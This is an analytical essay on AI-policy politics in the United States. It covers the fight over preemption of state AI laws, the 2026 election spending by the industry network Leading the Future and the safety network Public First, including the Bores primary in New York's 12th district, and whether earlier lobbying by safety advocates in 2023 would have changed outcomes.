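The groups objected partly to the wording. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* warned that companies would use the "extremely broad" clause in court to strike down state laws Congress never meant to touch. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that the law professor Zephyr Teachout made a similar point at an ARI press conference. The Demand Progress letter acknowledged that some of the draft's provisions were worthwhile but argued against accepting a ban on state laws to get them, since Congress could pass them separately "whenever it likes".

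That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because the safety measures were unlikely to pass on their own while Republicans like Steve Scalise controlled the House. Scalise, the majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", and Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law in the three years since the Senate hearings of 2023.

Leicht gives a better account of the groups' reasoning. They expected a later deal to be better than this one, because public concern was rising and states kept passing laws. They also depended on the coalition that had beaten the moratorium. Most unions and child safety groups would never accept losing state laws in exchange for narrow rules on frontier AI, and ARI would have had to break with them to support the draft. Leicht considers neither choice unreasonable, but he objects that the whole movement made the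 same bet because so few organisations existed to make a different one.

Whether they were right to refuse depends on what the draft would have added. Leicht describes it as a federal version of the strongest state laws on frontier AI, with better enforcement. If so, advocates concerned only with catastrophe would mainly have given up the chance for states to go further during those three years. That could be a serious loss in a field that changes so quickly, but ARI made a different complaint in its advertisements.

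The bill would probably have failed even without the refusal. Industry groups also opposed it, the White House was sceptical of strict requirements, and Leicht himself thinks it was never likely to pass. Public First had not ruled out every trade, either. Carson said in July that if Washington produced a comprehensive approach, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order". After the November elections, the network's position looked firmer. Its goals for 2027 included federal AI laws that leave states free to make their own rules, according to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026), a Russian-language news report on the group's internal memo.

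## What did each side's campaign money achieve in the 2026 elections?

In 2026 the AI industry's network, Leading the Future, and the safety advocates' network, Public First, mostly spent money on different races. The main exception was the June primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future got the result it wanted there, but one of its largest donors soon withdrew a gift. In November Leading the Future had a much higher share of winning candidates than Public First, largely because it had picked safer seats.

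### The primary in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's transparency law for developers of large AI models. He put AI at the centre of his campaign for Congress. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, he proposed compulsory reporting and independent safety tests for the most advanced models, and contingency plans that might include a kill switch. In April he also proposed a tax on AI to fund direct payments to displaced workers.

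By June, Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed. The network seems to have copied the crypto industry's 2024 campaign against Senator Sherrod Brown. Its advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir and taken donations from its employees, even though one of the network's own donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. This attack presumably worked better on Manhattan Democrats than one about AI regulation would have.

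Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million opposing Bores, and Public First's spent about $15 million supporting him, according to CNBC's count of federal filings, cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Transformer lists two more committees that supported him. One, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million, and the other, funded by AI workers and people with links to effective altruism, spent $2.5 million. Outside spending for Bores therefore totaled about $21 million, two and a half times what Leading the Future spent against him. He lost to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, by 39 percent to 35.

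The result is weak evidence of the power of either side's money, because Lasher was the favourite from the start. The governor and the departing congressman, Jerry Nadler, endorsed him, and he had at least $10 million in backing from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Together, Bloomberg's money and Leading the Future's came to about $18 million of outside spending that favoured Lasher, not far below the total for Bores.

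Some advocates think the attacks helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the safety group Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat" (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). The attacks brought him national press coverage. On the prediction market Kalshi, his chance of winning rose from 10 percent in November 2025, when the network entered the race, to 31 percent the day before the vote, but Lasher's also rose, from 61 percent to 68. Most of Bores's gain must therefore have come from the other candidates, whose combined chances fell from 29 percent to 1. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway as the crowded field narrowed.

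There isn't much sign that the money for Bores won him votes late in the race either. He trailed by nine points in an independent poll in April. In May, every poll had the gap at four points or less, and some had him ahead. Much of the safety groups' spending came after those polls, and he lost by four points. That spending may have stopped him from falling further behind, but polls can't show whether it did.

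If Leading the Future wanted to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of Congress, it failed. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a national moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. Bores would probably have put more time and technical knowledge into AI bills than Lasher will, so the industry gained something. But Leading the Future's network didn't publicly celebrate Bores's defeat, and issued only a general statement about national rules with "strong and smart guardrails".

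Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thought both sides' real audience was other politicians. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that Leading the Future wanted to show that anyone who led a push for AI rules without the industry's input would become a target, and Public First wanted to show that it would support such a person. By that standard Public First did reasonably well, since it showed it would outspend the industry for an ally, but it didn't get a victory to show the next candidate.

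The threat also failed to silence some of its targets. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, won his state senate election after criticising AI super PACs and resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. The threat may still have worked on other politicians, since election results would not show who had decided to stay quiet about AI.

### What the race cost the industry's donors

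After the Bores race, Greg Brockman withdrew a $25 million gift to Leading the Future under pressure from OpenAI employees. The gift was three times what Leading the Future had spent against Bores, and almost half of what the network is said to have spent in the whole campaign. Brockman had already given $25 million earlier in the year (NDTV Profit).

In mid-October a spokesperson for Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among the network's donors, said that Conway would not donate to it again. Conway also started a separate effort to repair relations between Silicon Valley and the Democrats. His known gift was small, but a network that seeks allies in both parties needs some Democratic donors. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

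The fight helped Public First Action raise money. The group said it raised $20 million over ten days in June, a period that included the primary.

### The totals, and why they disagree

A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit has the fullest count of both networks' results after the November elections. The federal figures in the table come from CNBC and cover only independent expenditures.

| Measure | Leading the Future | Public First |
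|---|---|---|
| Total spending in the campaign | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Independent expenditures in primaries, to 20 October | About $26 million | $32.1 million, including other safety groups |
| Independent expenditures in general elections, to 20 October | About $8 million | $6.9 million, including other safety groups |

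Leading the Future had 41 to 43 wins, a success rate of 85 to 90 percent. The range depends on two uncalled races, one of them for a Senate seat in Mississippi. Public First's success rate was 59 percent.

CNBC put the two sides' combined independent expenditures at about $78.5 million by 20 October, with 74 percent in primaries. The four amounts in the table add up to only $73 million. The two primary figures total $58.1 million, which is 74 percent of $78.5 million, so the missing $5.5 million was probably general-election money that the summary left out. Stan reports that a tracker run by the writer Molly White shows almost the same total, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

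The networks' own totals add up to at least $117 million. Spending in the last two weeks explains little of the difference, because Leading the Future's general-election spending reached only about $10 million by the end. Federal filings also leave out state races, such as the one for governor of Florida, where Leading the Future spent more than $2 million. Independent expenditures don't include salaries, polling, or issue advertisements with no appeal for votes. Public First also gave $3 million to another committee that supported Scott Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

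Transfers between committees also make spending easy to overcount. By 14 October Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.2 million, but $47 million of that went to other committees, and it had reported no independent expenditures (Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*). Adding the $47 million to what those committees then spent on advertising would count much of it twice. The $54 million total is close to the main committee's payments, so it may include money that its affiliates received but never spent.

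Public First's money often passed through even more accounts. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, traced $1 million from Public First Action to Public First PAC, which sent $4 million to the network's Democratic super PAC and $300,000 to its Republican one. Public First Action also gave $15.4 million directly to the Democratic super PAC and $7.9 million directly to the Republican one, bringing its gifts to the three super PACs to $24.3 million.

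Some of Leading the Future's spending is harder to trace. The network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

### What a win rate measures

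Leading the Future's win rate, like that of the crypto super PAC Fairshake in 2024, is weak evidence of influence. A committee that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning, and eight who each have an even chance, should expect 38 wins from the first group and four from the second, even if its advertisements have no effect. That total, 42 wins out of 48, is about what Leading the Future achieved.

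These odds are invented, but the network did favour safe seats. Sledge (2026) compared federal filings with independent race ratings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* and found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. In most of the races the network funded, a reader of the ratings could have predicted the winner before the money arrived.

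White's *Election results* covers primary spending by crypto and AI committees, counted together, in 88 seats. The committees got the outcome they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of their money went to the winning side, because they lost some of the races where they spent the most, including the Bores race.

Backing likely winners can still be worth the money, because a new member of Congress in a safe seat may serve for decades and remember who helped early on. Leading the Future told TechCrunch that primaries were the better place to spend because it could make candidates known to voters and shape their approach to AI policy. This is plausible, since fewer people vote in primaries and a party label doesn't help them choose. But it means the network was buying goodwill, which a win rate doesn't measure.

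In March, all three Republicans whom Leading the Future had supported won their House primaries. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* said that their Republican-leaning seats "all but" guaranteed three new allies in Congress, but one of the three, Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina, lost in November.

### The races that were in doubt

The network spent more backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than it spent on any other candidate in the general election. Two super PACs with ties to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her, much of it in the final weeks. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost with 46.5 percent of the vote (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*).

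The loss was embarrassing for the network but is poor evidence that its money was useless. Donald Trump had carried South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, so the swing against the Republicans was more than 18 points, and few advertising campaigns could have reversed that. One of the super PACs also joined the race because Graham was already in trouble. Spending on a struggling candidate tends to look ineffective whatever difference it made, just as spending in a safe seat tends to look effective.

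Public First has a better claim to have changed a result in North Carolina, where it spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman, in her March primary. The day after the vote, she led by just over 1,000 votes. The advertising could have decided the race by winning just over 500 voters from her nearest rival, which is plausible for that much money. As the incumbent, though, she might have won without it. Foushee now co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and has promised to regulate chatbots.

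Public First did worse in Florida's 25th district. Its Republican arm spent nearly $1.6 million helping Scott Singer win his primary, but he then lost to the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. Leading the Future had spent only $310,000 on Moskowitz.

Guardrails Alliance, the smaller safety super PAC, spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and another $300,000 for his challenger, Angela Gonzales-Torres, who defeated him. Both are Democrats, so the national swing against Republicans can't explain the result. Voters may have had other reasons to replace him, but this one race is the safety side's best evidence from November that its money could hurt a sitting member of Congress.

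Public First also helped to elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had championed a sweeping AI law in Colorado's legislature. These may be the most useful wins for the safety movement, because both men know how to write an AI bill and get it through a legislature. It is unclear how much the money contributed, since Wiener ran in heavily Democratic San Francisco and Rutinel was a Democrat in a very good year for Democrats. But their elections show that a politician could write a strict AI law, attract the industry's hostility and still be elected to Congress.

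### The national swing

Democrats won control of Congress, Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. They won in places where they had seemed to have no chance, and a candidate's party predicted the result much better than the source of the candidate's AI money did. In the closest races, most Republicans whom either network supported lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Voters do not seem to have treated the two networks' Republicans very differently, although Leading the Future's wanted lighter rules and Public First's wanted stricter ones.

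Much larger sums also failed. Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million to support Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Trump's own super PAC spent $471 million and ended the elections with almost no cash left (Political Wire, *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash*, 2026). The AI groups' $78.5 million was about 2.5 percent of the $3.1 billion that outside groups had put into congressional races by 24 October (UA.News, *Independent groups spent $3.1 billion on US congressional elections*).

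### The public mood on AI

Voters had also turned against AI by November. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good. In other exit polling, 56 percent called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote. A CNBC survey found that 52 percent of registered voters wanted companies to pause developing advanced AI until Congress passed rules for it, while 32 percent wanted them to continue.

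How much AI seems to matter to voters depends on how pollsters ask, so the polls are weak evidence that it decided the elections. When Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI came 29th in importance, even though it had risen more than any other. That result was available by June, and concern grew over the summer, so both findings may be accurate. But people who are asked directly about a subject in the news tend to say it matters to them, while people who rank issues have to weigh it against others, such as prices or health care.

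The votes on data centres are cleaner evidence because no candidate or party was on the ballot. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures, while NDTV Profit puts the number of cities that voted for restrictions at 43. But people can oppose a large building that uses a lot of water and electricity without fearing human extinction, and someone who wants the data centre built in another state may have no view on safety tests. The opposition also had limits. In Utah's June primary, Representative Blake Moore, who never opposed a proposed data centre outright, beat a challenger who had made it a central issue.

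Several Democrats campaigned effectively on AI, including Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio two years after his defeat, partly by appealing to unease about data centres. His return suggests that even after spending heavily to defeat a candidate, the industry may face the same candidate again.

The networks' advertisements often did not mention AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA", Trump's movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. Someone who saw only these advertisements would not have known that the race had anything to do with AI, so the mood probably came more from news and personal experience than from either network's campaign.

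Sledge's sources thought the public's anger explained why the networks spent so little in contested races after the summer. That is plausible for Leading the Future, whose support could by then embarrass candidates. It explains less about Public First, which also held back even though it was on the popular side.

### Candidates who went their own way

Leading the Future could not count on the candidates it supported to share its position on AI regulation. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became governor-elect of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulations that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" to make sure that AI develops carefully, but the network also says it wants national guardrails. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly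 $600,000 in support, stayed closer to its position and stressed American innovation and competitiveness.

Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. Leading the Future ended the elections with just over $20 million in the bank and said it would spend again in 2028. That may be harder among Democrats. In November their national committee presented a rule that would bar presidential candidates from its debates unless they denounce certain ads that outside groups buy to help them in the primaries. The rule covers both super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups, so it would apply to both AI networks.

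## Would lobbying groups and campaign money have changed the outcome in 2023?

Some people warned at the time that AI safety advocates were wasting their opportunity. In The Hill, Bradley Tusk called for a political campaign and wrote that the extinction statement alone would be "little more than a well-intentioned, ineffective start". Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts a similar argument that the writer Erik Hoel made in 2023. Hoel argued that activism was the right response to climate change in 1970, even though nobody had a foolproof plan. He wanted AI safety advocates to copy what had worked for climate activists, "basically panic, lobbying, and outrage".

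Two years later, Green-Lowe explained in *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)* that the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had concentrated on Congress because federal laws last longer than executive orders or state rules. By that reasoning, the policies advocates won in their best year were easy to undo.

Anton Leicht accepts the argument only if advocates believed 2023 was their only chance to get binding rules. In that case, he wrote in Tech Policy Press, they should have gone "more all in". If they expected other chances, he thinks they pushed too hard.

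The argument holds only if four things are true: the attention was temporary, it could not become law without organised pressure, advocates could have bought that pressure in time, and the pressure would have moved enough legislators.

### Did the attention fade?

In Congress, Senator Schumer's forums ended in a document with few concrete recommendations beyond more investment in AI, according to Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*. An Irish Times column from May 2024, *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more*, already said the safety movement's influence "may have waned".

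Public concern, by contrast, grew. Elmore, in *Overton window shift amnesia*, recalls that when she began organising PauseAI US, safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause polled well but mattered little to voters. Within three years, she writes, Americans ranked the danger from AI above abortion and guns. Other polls put AI much lower, but few show the public losing interest. In October 2025 Gallup found that 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Voters' concern therefore grew without a 2023 campaign to sustain it, which weakens the argument that advocates missed their only chance that year.

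Other advantages were temporary, such as the demand for neutral experts that Leicht describes. By 2025 an aide could find out with one search which side an expert had taken on California's SB 1047.

The White House also changed hands. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an insider's list of reasons for pessimism, describes AI governance after the 2024 election as playing on "hard mode". The list also includes weak company commitments, fast technical progress and disappointing research. It does not include a shortage of lobbyists, but its author wrote it quickly, so the omission is only weak evidence. Still, a sympathetic administration was probably advocates' most valuable asset in 2023, and a lobbying group could not have kept it in office.

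### How attention becomes law

Britain is the best evidence that attention can produce policy without a campaign. Leicht credits the creation of the UK's AI Safety Institute and the international summit at Bletchley to repeated meetings between safety advocates and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. But a prime minister can found an institute and host a summit without the votes that a statute needs.

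Leicht describes three ways to make politicians give an issue priority. Voters can care about it strongly, a major party can adopt it, or its supporters can propose something that both parties can pass quietly with little political risk. Lobbyists are most useful for quiet deals, because they can find sponsors, settle the wording and get a provision into a larger bill. Campaign money can push candidates, and perhaps eventually a party, to take a position. Neither lobbyists nor campaign money can, within a few months, make voters care more about extinction than about prices.

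A licensing scheme for AI developers would have been politically difficult even if it cost the government little. Opponents could call it bureaucratic or a gift to China, and turn it into a party fight. A small study or a new testing office would have attracted much less resistance. Lobbying alone was therefore less likely to win the laws that advocates most wanted than these smaller measures.

Advocates might also have gained more from allies than from money. Lawfare argues that people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms such as bias helped "clear the field for tech lobbyists" by attacking each other. A few experienced organisers might have reduced that damage in 2023 at little cost. In 2025, many of the same groups came together in the coalition that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws.

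### What advocates could have had ready

The Center for AI Policy shows how slowly a group can grow when it starts during the crisis it wants to influence. Volunteers founded it in June 2023. Green-Lowe joined as legislative director but soon also had to manage the team, recruit staff and write every funding application, because the centre had no fundraiser until October 2024. The centre released its model bill ten months after it was founded.

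More money would have sped this up. A rich donor could have hired an established lobbying firm in June 2023 and had people visiting offices within weeks. The AI industry later showed how quickly experienced operatives can set up a network of super PACs. But Leicht warns in *The Flood* that people in Washington are suspicious of newcomers who spend heavily without a record. He thinks a new organisation needs a record of its own, time to test its messages, and senior people whom others already trust. A donor can hire those people, but building a record and testing messages still takes time.

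The lobbyists would also have had very little to lobby for. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a one-page framework for AI regulation in September 2023 and never turned it into a bill, according to Green-Lowe. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a two-page framework in April 2024, and they and their experienced staff took until December to turn it into a bill. The bill was fairly narrow, covering the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction but not the risk that an AI system might pursue goals of its own. A well-funded group that started in June 2023 and also took eight months would have finished in February 2024.

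A lobby could have helped Hawley and Blumenthal with drafting, which might have turned their one-page framework into a bill sooner. Congress would still have had to hold hearings, amend the bill and vote on it. The Congress of 2023 and 2024 passed very little on any subject, and Green-Lowe calls it historically slow and unproductive.

An earlier start would have solved much of this. *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023) asks why efforts to convince the wider world had not begun 10 or 15 years before. Ten years of lobbying would have been hard to justify when few people in Congress wanted to discuss the subject. Starting in 2021 would have been more realistic, since Sam Bankman-Fried's network was already building a pandemic lobby and the Future of Life Institute was already lobbying Congress. A group founded that year could have had a draft bill and some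 friendly congressional aides by the Senate hearing in May 2023. But its donors would have had to pay for it before ChatGPT gave anyone outside the field a reason to listen.

### What lobbying and donations buy

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists, is the broadest study of which side wins policy disputes in Washington. They asked a random sample of lobbyists which issues they were working on, and followed 98 of those issues across two Congresses, from 1999 to 2002. On about six in ten, policy had not changed after four years. The side with more money won only about half the time. When policy did change, it was often after the presidency passed from Clinton to Bush.

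This suggests that safety groups did not need to match Microsoft's budget. The other finding is less encouraging for them, because the status quo in 2023 was that no federal law covered catastrophic AI risks, and advocates were trying to replace it within months. Policy on a typical issue in the study had less than an even chance of changing in four years, and many of those issues were smaller than regulating a new industry.

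Money could still affect outcomes despite its weak link to success. Groups may spend most when they expect to lose, and many of the issues had rich organisations on both sides. Baumgartner and his colleagues found their issues by asking lobbyists, so they could not study causes that had no lobbyist. Safety advocates had almost no lobbyists in early 2023, and going from none to a few may matter much more than going from 60 to 80.

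Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donations help people get meetings in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet local people about a bill. Kalla and Broockman randomly chose which offices would be told that the people were campaign donors, while the others were told only that they were constituents. Senior officials, including members of Congress, were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when told they would be meeting donors. Because the offices were chosen at random, the difference must come from the word "donors" and not from the people or the bill.

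Safety advocates already had access to the senators leading on AI, so donations would mainly have helped them reach the rest of Congress. That could have been valuable, since Green-Lowe was startled by how many congressional staff had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe, even after the hearings and forums. Without a PAC, his group later got half-hour meetings about once a quarter with most of the people who handled AI policy in Congress. Donors might have reached the chief of staff or the member instead. But Kalla and Broockman measured who came to the meeting, and a member who meets with a donor can still vote against the bill.

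Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) is more useful for judging the effect on laws themselves. Kang collected data on all federal energy legislation and the energy industry's lobbying from 2007 and 2008, and used a mathematical model to estimate how much the spending changed each policy's chance of becoming law. The effect was real but very small, but firms still earned an average return of more than 130 percent because the policies were worth so much to them.

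Lobbying can be an excellent investment and still rarely change the outcome. Suppose a company spends $1 million lobbying for a policy that would be worth $500 million to it. If the return is 130 percent, the company gets back $2.3 million on average, so the lobbying raised the policy's chance of passing by 0.46 percentage points. In more than 99 cases out of 100, the result would have been the same without the lobbying.

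The same reasoning applies to people who want to prevent a catastrophe. Someone who thinks a safety law could save millions of lives should be willing to pay for a small increase in its chances. So funders may have been wrong to spend so little on lobbying in 2023, even if more spending would almost certainly have changed nothing that year. Much of the argument over the lack of lobbying confuses whether it was worth funding with whether it would have changed the outcome. The comparison with energy companies is imperfect, because they had been lobbying for decades. A new group's first million dollars might achieve more than another million from an energy company, or might only go toward learning how Congress works.

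Public endorsements are a cheaper form of influence. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, by a former employee, cites research that bills with more endorsements attract more co-sponsors, and state-level studies suggesting that interest group support helps bills get out of committee. The centre was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, although the bill would have cost just $5 million. Green-Lowe thinks that when endorsements are missing, Congress infers that experts don't consider a risk important. The lack of endorsements may be the best example of a problem that a few more lobbyists could have fixed immediately. However, groups tend to endorse bills that already look promising, so the research may overstate what an endorsement adds.

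In Britain, ControlAI, which presses for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, briefed more than 150 lawmakers in a little over a year, and 112 supported its campaign, according to *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*. The campaign statement openly mentioned extinction, although policy experts had warned the group that politicians would not listen to such talk. A US group could have tried the same kind of direct persuasion in 2023.

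A critic commenting on the article said that only 35 of the 112 sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members, and that 33 members had signed a separate motion about the dangers of chatbots. He looked up five of the 35 and found that one had given a speech about superintelligence. Another commenter distinguished signing a vague statement from passing a law that would cost companies a lot of money. ControlAI's results suggest that advocates in 2023 could have persuaded many more legislators to express concern, but not that those legislators would have voted for a licensing law.

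### Passing a law and stopping one

A federal bill usually has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, and then the president has to sign it. If a bill had an even chance at each of these five stages, its chance of becoming law would be 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3 percent. A very good lobby that raised the chance at every stage to 60 percent would more than double the total, to about 8 percent, but the bill would still fail about 92 times out of 100.

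The real stages are not independent, since a bill that passes the House easily will probably do better in the Senate. But an opponent has a simpler task, because one hostile committee chair can be enough to stop a bill. The technology companies did not need Congress to act in 2023, so they could win by letting the session end.

In 2025 the companies wanted a federal moratorium on state AI rules, and the safety groups had to stop it, which is easier than passing a law. Their success suggests that even modest lobbying capacity is worth having when a cause has something to defend, but it doesn't show that the same groups could have passed a bill in 2023.

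### What an early campaign might have cost

Campaign spending in 2023 could have made the industry organise sooner. *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, published by From the New World and hostile to the movement, attributes the movement's early success to a "political vacuum" in which most academics and companies had little reason to approach legislators. Leicht thinks opponents can easily counter political money that attracts attention, using a fraction of the funds. On this view, the lack of a visible political operation helped advocates in 2023.

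But IBM, Meta and their allies organised anyway, and were winning over lawmakers by the spring of 2024, when the safety side still had no notable PAC to provoke them. Holding back probably delayed the industry by less than a year. President Biden issued his executive order in that time, though, and an organised industry might have weakened it. A super PAC launched in the summer of 2023 could therefore have lost advocates one of their few wins. Hiring a few lobbyists would have been much less risky, because companies saw new lobbying registrations all the time.

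More pressure would also have meant more alarming claims, and some of the claims advocates did make damaged their cause. Leicht wrote in December 2024 that warnings about AI-designed pathogens had left some officials more worried than the evidence at the time justified, which hurt the advocates' credibility when later studies found limited risks. Techdirt's *2024* likewise attributes that year's setbacks to people who "took it too far" in 2023. But Techdirt is a harsh critic of the movement, and AI companies had commercial reasons to oppose regulation no matter how calmly anyone argued for it.

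A campaign also risked tying AI safety to one party, as many funders feared. The issue became partisan even without a campaign, because Republicans associated it with Biden's order. Leicht describes the result as the worst of both worlds. Republicans punished AI safety as a Democratic cause, but no prominent Democrat campaigned on it in 2024, and few protested when Vice President Vance rejected safety as the theme of the international AI summits. Election money might have given some Democrats a reason to defend AI safety, but it would have tied the issue more closely to their party unless donors had also supported Republican candidates. They probably could have found a few, since Hawley was already working on AI rules with Blumenthal.

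The FTX scandal is a stronger objection to campaign money than to lobbying. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange had collapsed only six months before the extinction statement. A new super PAC funded by another billionaire from the same movement would have made its donors the main story in any race it entered. One contributor to *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* notes that the press and the public remained largely sympathetic to AI safety despite FTX. That sympathy is a poor guide to how candidates would have felt, because they would have had to ask voters for support after taking the money.

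Advocates stayed out of elections, but their money still drew suspicion. Politico published its investigation of the congressional fellows in October 2023 under the headline *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Techdirt's *2023* describes a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" that had received half a billion dollars from effective altruism since 2014. Advocates already had the reputation of a powerful lobby when they had only a few lobbyists, so hiring ten more would not have made their reputation much worse. Green-Lowe says that his group's patient work with journalists shifted their interest from the movement's donors to its proposals. He wrote this while asking for donations, but his former colleague also remembers the coverage improving.

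### Being ready for 2024 and 2025

Lobbyists hired in mid-2023 would have had nearly a year to meet with lawmakers before the industry's campaign reached Congress in the spring of 2024. When Representative Ted Lieu asked exactly what harm an AI law would prevent, someone he already knew could have answered him. The answer might not have won his vote, but it would have made it harder for the companies to present their view as the only practical one.

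The most realistic gain from better lobbying was probably a small one. Leicht thinks advocates should have used their first opportunity to build, fund and protect government safety institutes, which attract less opposition than rules for companies. Congress has to pass a defence bill and government funding every year, even when it passes little else, and a short provision can be added to either. In 2025 several congressional offices invited Green-Lowe's group to suggest AI safety measures for these bills, and it submitted 15 proposals. A group with professional staff could have done the same in 2024, and asked Congress to write the new US AI Safety Institute into law before the presidential election. In June 2026 the institute's successor still had no statute of its own, and advocates were being offered one in exchange for giving up state laws.

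Even this request would have needed Republican support in a divided Congress, and a law can't force a hostile administration to run an office well. But the request was small, its supporters would have had a year to prepare it, and they would have needed only a few friendly members on the right committees, far less support than a licensing law needed.

Election money might have mattered most for SB 1047 once the bill needed only Governor Gavin Newsom's signature, because changing one governor's mind is much easier than finding 60 votes in the U.S. Senate. But a super PAC could not have answered his policy objection, if he meant it.
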